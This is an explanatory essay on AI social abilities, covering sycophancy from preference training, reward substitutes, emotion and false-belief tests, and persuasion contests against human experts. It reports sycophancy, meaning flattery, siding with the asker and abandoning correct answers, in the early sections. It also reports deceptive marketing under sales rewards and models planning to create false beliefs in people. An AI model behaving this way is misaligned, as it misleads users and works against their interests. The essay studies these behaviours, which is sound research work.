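After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions. Preference training comes next. Human or AI judges see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward r to each answer so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

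This is the Elo formula on a different scale, so again only the gap matters.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A praises the plan, answer B points out the flaw, and judges choose A 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 in favour of flattery, which is equivalent to a lead of only 70 Elo points.

The next step can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Training pushes the model towards answers with a high reward, while a penalty of strength β limits how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. In the mathematical ideal, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). If the model initially chose A and B equally often and β is 1, it ends up flattering people 60% of the time, which matches the judges' preferences. But if β is 0.1, a common setting in some methods, the odds become 1.5 to the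 power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and the model flatters people 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal. Still, the formula treats the choices of the 40% of judges who preferred to hear about the hole as noise around a single score.

The 60% figure is realistic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices between two answers. In many pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures imply reward gaps of about 0.36 and 0.10.

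Users are often right, so agreeing with them is worrying mainly when they are wrong. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people preferred the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one 23 percentage points more often in Chatbot Arena, 3 points more often in HH-RLHF, and slightly less often in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users about their own conversations, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. How much flattery a model learns therefore depends partly on whom its developers ask for preferences and how they ask.

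AI judges can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with models trained to play down the same values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

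### Sycophancy in use

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A model needs some skill at reading people to pick up what a user hopes to hear, but sycophancy is bad for a lasting relationship because constant praise has little value.

Measured rates of sycophancy vary a lot depending on what counts as sycophancy. In SycEval, a 2025 study, Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers of three commercial models, and the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. The change was from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%, so the 58% figure overstates the problem.

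Social sycophancy may matter more for someone who works with people. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more often than human advisers did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party was asking. If the heads of sales and engineering each consulted such a model about their quarrel, both might become more convinced that the other was to blame.

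Giving a model information about the user seems to make inappropriate agreement worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Human mediators also need to know the people they deal with, but they must still be able to disagree with them.

At least some models that give a sycophantic answer could have given the right one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Early in the computation, these heads pass on the user's opinion, which then biases the answer the model retrieves. Switching them off greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact, so a developer may be able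 to make a model less sycophantic without making it less knowledgeable.

### When sycophancy appears

Researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. The researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer under pushback, agreed with a stated opinion, or protected the user's self-image.

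| Behaviour | Model | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Drops a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Drops a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
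| Agrees with an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in agreeing with opinions and protecting self-image came earlier, during fine-tuning. The largest increase after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final stage that used checkable rewards, although those rewards don't directly favor flattery.

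Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role. That seems right for these models, but it doesn't explain where the flattery in the fine-tuning data came from. Developers often have existing chatbots write the example conversations, and those chatbots may have been through preference training themselves. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how easily a model can inherit sycophancy. In the experiments, one model wrote the preferred answers in the preference data and another wrote the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was compared with the second, the more sycophantic the newly trained model became, even though no single example contained flattery. Filtering out suspicious examples didn't help unless the researchers threw away much of the data.

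Feedback in later stages can also matter more in a large commercial system. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o very flattering. The company said this was partly because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### Why people are harder to learn from than proofs

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model might write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, for example. A program scores them, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the solutions that scored above the group's average. No human needs to know how to solve the problem. Newsroom America reports that this method drove the gains in mathematics and code, but that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined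 or slow to confirm.

Social results, such as a repaired friendship, can take months to appear and are hard to measure reliably. Suppose a mediator can open a meeting in two ways, and the settlement still holds six months later in 60% of disputes with one opening and 50% with the other. A researcher would need almost 400 disputes with each opening to detect this difference reliably. If the records are wrong about one settlement in five, because people say that all is well when it isn't, the number rises to almost 1,100. Even then, the researcher wouldn't know which sentences had helped. The effects of how someone leads a team are even harder to measure, because the result also depends on the market, the budget and who resigned.

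Persuasion is an exception, because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a short conversation. Such feedback has already made models more persuasive. For most other social skills, developers need a substitute for the outcome they care about.

### Substitute rewards

One substitute is a simulated conversation partner. In Sotopia, a 2023 system, two language models play characters with private goals, and a judge, which can be another model, rates how well each character did. Sotopia-π, a 2024 paper, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. By GPT-4's ratings, the model was then about as good as GPT-4 at achieving its characters' goals. Human raters scored it lower, and the paper concluded that AI judges overestimate models trained this way.

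Sotopia-RL, from 2025, estimated how much each remark contributed to the outcome of a conversation and rewarded the model accordingly. It counted the effect on the relationship as well as the goal. The trained model scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goals in the hard scenarios, ahead of earlier methods. But the partner and the judge were still language models, which might accept things that people would resent.

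Emotion scores are another substitute. RLVER, a 2025 project, trained models with a simulated user that had a personality and a hidden need. The simulated user updated its mood score after each reply, and that score became the reward. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a related test from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, while its mathematics and coding skills stayed about the same. This shows that developers can greatly change how a model talks to people without improving its analytic skill. But the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so it doesn't show how much better the model would be for a real person.

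Companies can also train models on real outcomes if these arrive quickly. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a model to write advertisements, using a reward fitted to past click rates. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, its advertisements got 6.7% more clicks from real customers than those of a model trained only to imitate good ones. But clicks measure attention, and a customer who clicks may still regret the purchase.

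Rewarding a model for sales can also make it more deceptive. In a 2025 experiment, El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. A human salesperson on commission also has a reason to deceive, but risks losing their reputation with customers who come back. A reward based on a one-off sale leaves out that risk.

### Whether the gap will close

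*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar case from work inside AI companies. Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates overstate the length of task that AI can complete there 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, and that the gap is growing.

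The opposing view is that feedback will become available as people use AI in more parts of their lives. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay that future systems will learn mostly from experience, with rewards taken from real results. An assistant that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate and sleep. Similarly, a system that mediates thousands of disputes could learn which settlements lasted, and practise in simulation while it waits for those results. A large company could easily collect a number of cases that no single researcher could.

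Recent studies of judgement in research offer evidence for both sides. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models choose experiments on a fixed problem while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' result with less than half the computing power. By that measure, the best models' skill had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Designing experiments takes judgement, but the results were scored. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

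Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *IdeaTaste*. They compared AI research proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, they measured resemblance to human work, so an approach that nobody had tried would count against a model.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) may be the test closest to the social case, because success depends on people's judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Discussion and keeping only the judgements they felt confident about raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. Keeping only comparisons with a clear difference in score left 92, on which the estimated agreement was 77%.

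The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model was probably worse than the humans and may have been little better than guessing. It did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, agreeing on 69%. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each proposal follows the question.

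Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. That fits the view that there is a gap, but a single set of results can't show whether it is growing. The 92 pairs are also too few to rank models with similar scores. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the model wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web.

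Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about the present, but their evidence doesn't show that the gap is permanent. Narayanan himself accepts that AI could overcome its limits in open-ended research in the near future. TasteVal suggests that models can improve quickly at a kind of judgement once somebody finds a good way to score it, but social skill is hard to score well. Simulated partners could plausibly teach a model to choose a sensible reply and cope with an interruption, if people regularly check that the simulation still resembles them. Sustaining a relationship for years is much harder to simulate, and the data companies collect most easily, such as ratings and clicks, record how people felt at the time. A company could instead wait to see which settlements held, but it would probably have replaced the model by the time it had the results.

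## Tests of understanding emotions and beliefs

A written test avoids the long wait for a real outcome, because somebody decides beforehand which answers are right. Psychologists have given both people and AI models questions like this one: A colleague has stolen Michael's idea, and others are unfairly congratulating the colleague. What would be the most effective thing for Michael to do?

- (a) Argue with the colleague
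- (b) Talk to his superior about it
- (c) Resent the colleague in silence
- (d) Steal an idea back

The right answer is (b), according to the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* (2025).

Psychologists build such a test by collecting emotional situations, often through interviews, writing several possible responses to each, and then settling on an answer key. Michael's item has the format of the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), for which experts chose the best action in each situation. Other tests take their keys from psychological theory. The score is usually the share of answers that match the key. The psychologists also try the test on a sample of people to find items that are too easy or too hard and to get an average score for later comparisons.

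### Six models on five tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests of this kind in the winter of 2024–25, running each model ten times per test. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The table also shows the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | Task | Guessing (%) | People (%) | Models (%) |
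|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action | 25 | 52 | 78 |
| STEU | Name the likely emotion or its cause | 20 | 60 | 78 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions in a longer story | 20 | 67 | 85 |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts about one's own problem | 50 | 56 | 86 |
| GECo Management | Choose how to treat an upset person at work | 20 | 45 | 75 |

All six models, which are now old, beat the human average on every test. But the 56% human average comes from the tests' original validation studies, whose participants were mostly students. In a later part of the same research, 467 people took the original tests, two of them shortened, and averaged 62%, which would reduce the gap to 19 points. Skilled people may also match or beat the models. On GEMOK-Blends, the models scored one standard deviation above the human average, so if scores follow a bell curve, about one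 person in six does at least as well.

The gap on GECo Regulation is the hardest to interpret. In one item, you have finished a big project, and your boss complains that you neglected the others. You choose two of four thoughts. Two count as helpful, such as remembering the client's praise, and two as unhelpful, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. People scored only 6 points above guessing. You're told to choose the thoughts you would have, so someone who broods and honestly admits it loses points. A model only has to recognise which thoughts are healthy. Schlegel and colleagues point out that people don't always perform at their best in emotional situations, while a model is never tired or in a bad mood. That is an advantage for a model that gives advice, but it also means that the test may measure people's habits and models' knowledge.

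The six models also largely got the same items right (an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), so someone who asks a second model to check the first one's reading of a quarrel may well get the same mistake.

### Test items written by ChatGPT

Writing a test item is harder in one way than answering it, because the writer also has to invent tempting wrong answers. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios with answer options and scoring keys. To check for copying, they asked 434 people to compare the new scenarios with the originals, and 88% of the new ones had no close match. They ran five online studies with the 467 people mentioned above. Each person took one original test and ChatGPT's version of it, without knowing that an AI had written one of them.

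The researchers wanted to show that the two versions were equally difficult. Because a small study can easily miss a real difference, they chose a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and tested for differences larger than that. The data ruled them out in both directions. Across all five studies, people averaged 62% on the original tests and 63% on ChatGPT's.

This equivalence holds only for the average of the five tests. ChatGPT's version of the STEM was far easier than the original (average scores were 93% and 69%), so it is not much use for telling skilled people from average ones. Its version of GEMOK-Blends was far harder than the original (47% and 68%). GECo Regulation became easier and GECo Management harder, so the differences largely cancelled out. Only the STEU versions were about equally difficult.

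Schlegel and colleagues could not establish that the new tests were equivalent to the originals in clarity, realism, variety of content, internal consistency or correlations with other tests, though the average differences were small. The University of Geneva nevertheless called them equally reliable, clear and realistic in its press release. The paper supports the more modest conclusion that ChatGPT-4 knew enough about emotional situations to draft usable items, though psychologists would still have to test them and remove weak ones.

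### NICE

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tested newer models on a wider range of social skills in May 2026. Their test has 137 items, which are set in Chinese contexts and cover 11 skills. Respondents rank three reactions from best to worst and get credit only if their whole ranking matches the experts', so guessing would score 17%. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75%. Fourteen adults with at least some university education averaged 70%.

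The models had their largest lead in social responsibility, where they scored 90% and people scored 73%. People were clearly ahead only in communication, with 52% against the models' 43%. That result depends on 12 items, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero, which can easily happen by chance in a comparison of 11 skills. The models also differed widely within communication. Claude Opus 4.7 answered all the items about conversations with several turns correctly, while Qwen3.6-plus answered none of them correctly.

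One communication item concerns a first meeting, and one possible reaction is to bow at 180 degrees. Most people (71%) ranked this last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second in all three of their runs. GPT-5.5 explained that the bow expressed politeness, although bowing that far would mean folding the body in half. Both models correctly chose the best reaction, so an ordinary multiple-choice item would not have revealed the error.

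### How a false-belief task works

The tests so far mostly concern feelings and how to respond to them. A false-belief task tests whether someone can keep another person's belief separate from the facts. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reproduces a version that the psychologist Michal Kosinski used with language models:

1. The story gives the facts. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate".
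2. Sam finds the bag. She has never seen it before and can't see inside, and she reads the label.
3. A control question asks what is in the bag. The answer, popcorn, shows that the respondent has followed the story.
4. The belief question asks what Sam believes is in the bag. The answer is chocolate.
5. A further question may ask about something that follows from the belief, such as what Sam is looking forward to eating.

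Respondents who answer the belief question from their own knowledge get it wrong. Children learn to answer from the character's point of view between about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). When Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 unfinished sentences about the story, it assigned a probability of 100% to "popcorn" for what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and 99% to "chocolate" for what she believes is in it.

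*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions that a respondent could also pass by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. OLMo 2 did something similar when it treated the word "thinks" as a sign of error. A careful test therefore includes stories in which the character knows the truth.

### The dispute over theory of mind

In early 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children (cited in Li, Chen and colleagues, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, 2026). He concluded that theory of mind had emerged as models got better at language.

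Ullman changed small details in the same stories, and GPT-3.5 failed. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark would think the cat was still in the basket, even though he had moved it.

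Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. An early version of Ullman's paper reported one failure too many, apparently because an extra space in the prompt changed the model's answer.

Some of these failures may have little to do with understanding minds. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model that misses this will get Sam's belief wrong however well it tracks beliefs. That is a fair defence of the model's theory of mind, but a mediator needs the common sense as well.

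Kosinski's paper appeared in a journal in 2024 with stricter controls and 40 new tasks written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. This age was lower than in 2023, although the model was better, because the new test was harder to pass by luck or habit. Also in 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human samples on a range of tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal remarks.

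Researchers still disagree about whether models have theory of mind, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) calls the question "contested". But much of the recent work examines how models pass these tests and what they can do with the ability. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how models pass, mainly using Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Some of its attention heads detect a mismatch between a representation, such as a belief, and the current state of the world, and other heads later in the computation retrieve the answer. The model also uses its mismatch detection for out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs, and for tasks that don't involve ordinary language. Recognizing a false belief therefore seems to depend partly on a general skill,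 as Tsvilodub and colleagues' results also suggested. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has parts that deal only with beliefs.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 very short stories to test separately whether a model recognises a person's false belief and whether it expects the person to act on that belief. In one story, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

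Leading models, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, correctly judged what the character knew in more than 95% of cases. But many of them, including those two, were at least 30 percentage points less accurate at predicting what the character would do. The exception was o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers and predicted correctly 84% of the time. One possible reason for the gap is that writers who mention mould usually intend somebody to find it, so a model trained on stories may expect the character to find it.

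Reminders and examples in the prompt can close part of the gap between identifying mental states and predicting behaviour. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B was right about mental states 99% of the time but about behaviour only 29% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model mostly predicted that people would act on facts it had correctly identified as unknown to them. A reminder of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63%. Adding examples with answers had a similar effect, but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26% to 14%. The study tested only three fairly small open models, so the effects may not be the same size in the best models.

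In the game studied in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), models did poorly at the inference itself, working out from events who knew what. Most did much better when the researchers listed each player's knowledge, although the list contained nothing new. Models that reason before acting typically wrote such a list themselves. This could also explain o1-preview's good result on SimpleToM, and it suggests that some of the difficulty will shrink as models get more time to think.

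Games with a payoff test the use of beliefs more directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk. The employer, a computer program that adapted to the player's habits, chose whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. Three older models earned less, but all three improved when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice first, and one of them, GPT-4.1, then matched the humans. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when it made predictions, although they were right less than half the time, so higher earnings don't always come from understanding the employer better. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

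Cooperation with limited communication is harder. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in a simulated house, where each has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table in a room its partner can't enter, and must then infer that the partner doesn't know the bowl is there. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information. On the hard set, none of the seven models succeeded on all three attempts at any task, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge.

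The zero on the hard set is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because the researchers generated that set mainly from examples of tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39% of tasks per attempt but answered only 28% of the belief questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 completed 13% of tasks and answered 34% of the questions correctly. Models often differ in how well they answer questions about beliefs and how well they act on them, but which they do better depends on the model and the task.

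### Causing beliefs in others

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The model has to bring about a belief by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, rather than by arguing with anyone as in ordinary persuasion. If the goal is for Olivia to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, the model can bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her to another room, and then move the machine to the lobby without her seeing.

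The researchers also turned each task into written questions about a finished story. The results below are for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | All questions right (%) | Goal achieved by action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

The four models answered the questions about equally well, but GPT-5 was far better at taking actions to achieve the goal. It was also the only model to beat the human participants, 40 people recruited online who had passed two easy screening tasks. GPT-5's written answers were a poor predictor of which tasks it would fail. It got at least one question wrong on 102 of the tasks but still achieved the goal by action on 74 of those (73%), not far below its overall rate.

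GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, which may mean that it relied more on associations with particular words. The simulated characters also go wherever the model sends them, whereas a real person asked to leave the room just before something important happened would probably become suspicious. Still, the study is good evidence that, by 2025, at least one model could plan around what other people would see and conclude. That ability is useful for both teaching and deception, although people and models both found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones.

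### Whether human tests are valid for machines

The most obvious worry is that the models have already seen the tests. The STEM and STEU items, for example, are available online. But the models in Schlegel and colleagues' study still missed about a fifth of them, and they scored 86% on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright and harder to find. Kosinski's new stories and Slater and colleagues' computer-generated tasks also make simple memorisation unlikely. Familiarity with the type of story is harder to rule out. GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark and the cat seems to come from having read many stories in which someone searches in the wrong place. The new emotional items ChatGPT wrote don't resolve this question, because Schlegel and colleagues gave them to people and not to other models.

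The answer keys are a second problem. Talking to the superior is sensible advice for Michael in general, but it could backfire if the superior is the colleague's closest friend. The experts who set the key may also share a culture. The emotional intelligence tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and NICE from China. Keys based on theory don't rely on majority opinion, but models have been trained on the theory too, so a high score may partly reflect what Thorndike called abstract intelligence. When experts set the key, no one can score higher by understanding a situation better than they do, so the test can show that a model agrees with experts more often than most people do, but not that it exceeds them. Games and planning tasks don't have this limit, because the result depends on what happens next.

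Tests that predict how people behave may not predict how a machine behaves. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions came across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. People usually acquire such knowledge by dealing with others, so their test scores are a reasonable sign of the skill. A model can acquire the knowledge without the practice. GPT-5, for example, received high marks for naming emotions but low ratings for dialogue in FACET. Kosinski argued that anyone who accepts false-belief tasks as a measure of theory of mind in children must either accept that models which pass have it too or stop trusting the tasks. Ullman rejects this choice because we already have good reasons to think that other people reason about minds, so a short test is enough for them, but a machine could pass in many ways that don't involve such reasoning. Ullman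 seems right about short tests, but the argument gets weaker as a model succeeds at more varied tasks, including ones where it has to act. For an employer, how a model succeeds matters mainly because it affects when the model will fail.

Finally, nearly all these tests replace faces and voices with text. The full GECo has a part in which people recognise emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it. They cite research that found software can recognise emotions from video and audio about as accurately as people. But recognising an emotion in a recording is only part of noticing it during a conversation, while also listening and deciding what to say. A written scenario makes this easier still, because the writer has already picked out the details that someone in the room would have to notice unaided, such as a colleague starting to cry or answering curtly.

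## Persuasion contests between AI and human experts

A persuasion contest is scored by how far each contestant moves people's opinions, so it can show that an AI system exceeds human experts, which a test with an expert answer key cannot.

The most thorough contest of this kind is reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, supported the work.

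### How the contests worked

In the first three experiments, paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific gave their views on one of ten UK policies. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy, even if it costs taxpayers money and keeps an unelected head of state. Each person answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was their attitude score. Software then matched them at random with an AI model or with a human persuader who was online. The two took turns typing, usually for about 14 minutes, and the person answered the three questions again. The researchers didn't tell anyone whether their partner was human.

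Other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, as a control to show how far scores drift without persuasion. For example, if people who start at 50 end at 51 after the control chat, 57 after talking to a debater and 61.6 after talking to an AI, then the debater's effect is 6 points, the AI's is 10.6, and the AI's lead is 4.6. The control chat isn't needed to calculate the lead, but it is needed to tell whether the debater or the AI persuaded anyone. The actual analysis also adjusted for people's starting scores and the policy they discussed.

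Four groups of people competed against AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with instructions to rely on facts and evidence.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Recruited on Prolific, with no contest to qualify | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
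| Elite debaters | Had competed at world championships; chose their issues, researched them and practised on real participants | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Worked for a UK fundraising firm; received the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

The humans had good reasons to try hard. The debaters competed for bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour and could also win prizes. They moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control chat, but the AI moved them almost twice as far.

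The leads also imply that the debaters, who were some of the world's best, were about 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people recruited online. That gap was smaller than the AI's lead over the debaters.

Earlier contests were much closer. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the speakers were. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, though results varied widely between models and between conversations and one-off messages.

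### Speed and facts

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote about 54. Someone who types 40 words a minute would need more than seven minutes, or half of a typical conversation, to write a reply as long as the AI's.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by coaching the debaters and limiting the AI. A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted AI. The researchers also held some of the models to the debaters' earlier pace, aiming for an average of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The coached debaters matched this slower AI.

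The restriction cut the number of factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across all human groups and AI versions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a clear advantage.

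A larger set of experiments without human opponents had already supported this fact-density explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, giving the models one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that seem more social did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's experiences and listens without judging.

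The evidence doesn't isolate facts as the cause, though. Restricting the AI changed the length of its replies, their speed and the number of claims they made, all at the same time. It also made the AI seem 7.5 points more human. A 294-word reply that arrives faster than anyone could type it is a strong hint that the writer is a machine, so many people in the unrestricted conversations may have guessed they were talking to an AI.

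People may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that labels made AI messages no less persuasive. Being known to be a machine therefore doesn't seem to put an AI at a disadvantage in these contests, and it may explain a little of the AI's lead.

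### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured behavior as well as opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

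People gave an average of 14.7 pence more after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. Compared with the control chat, the AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. An earlier version of the paper reported a difference of 10.8 pence and a ratio of nearly three.

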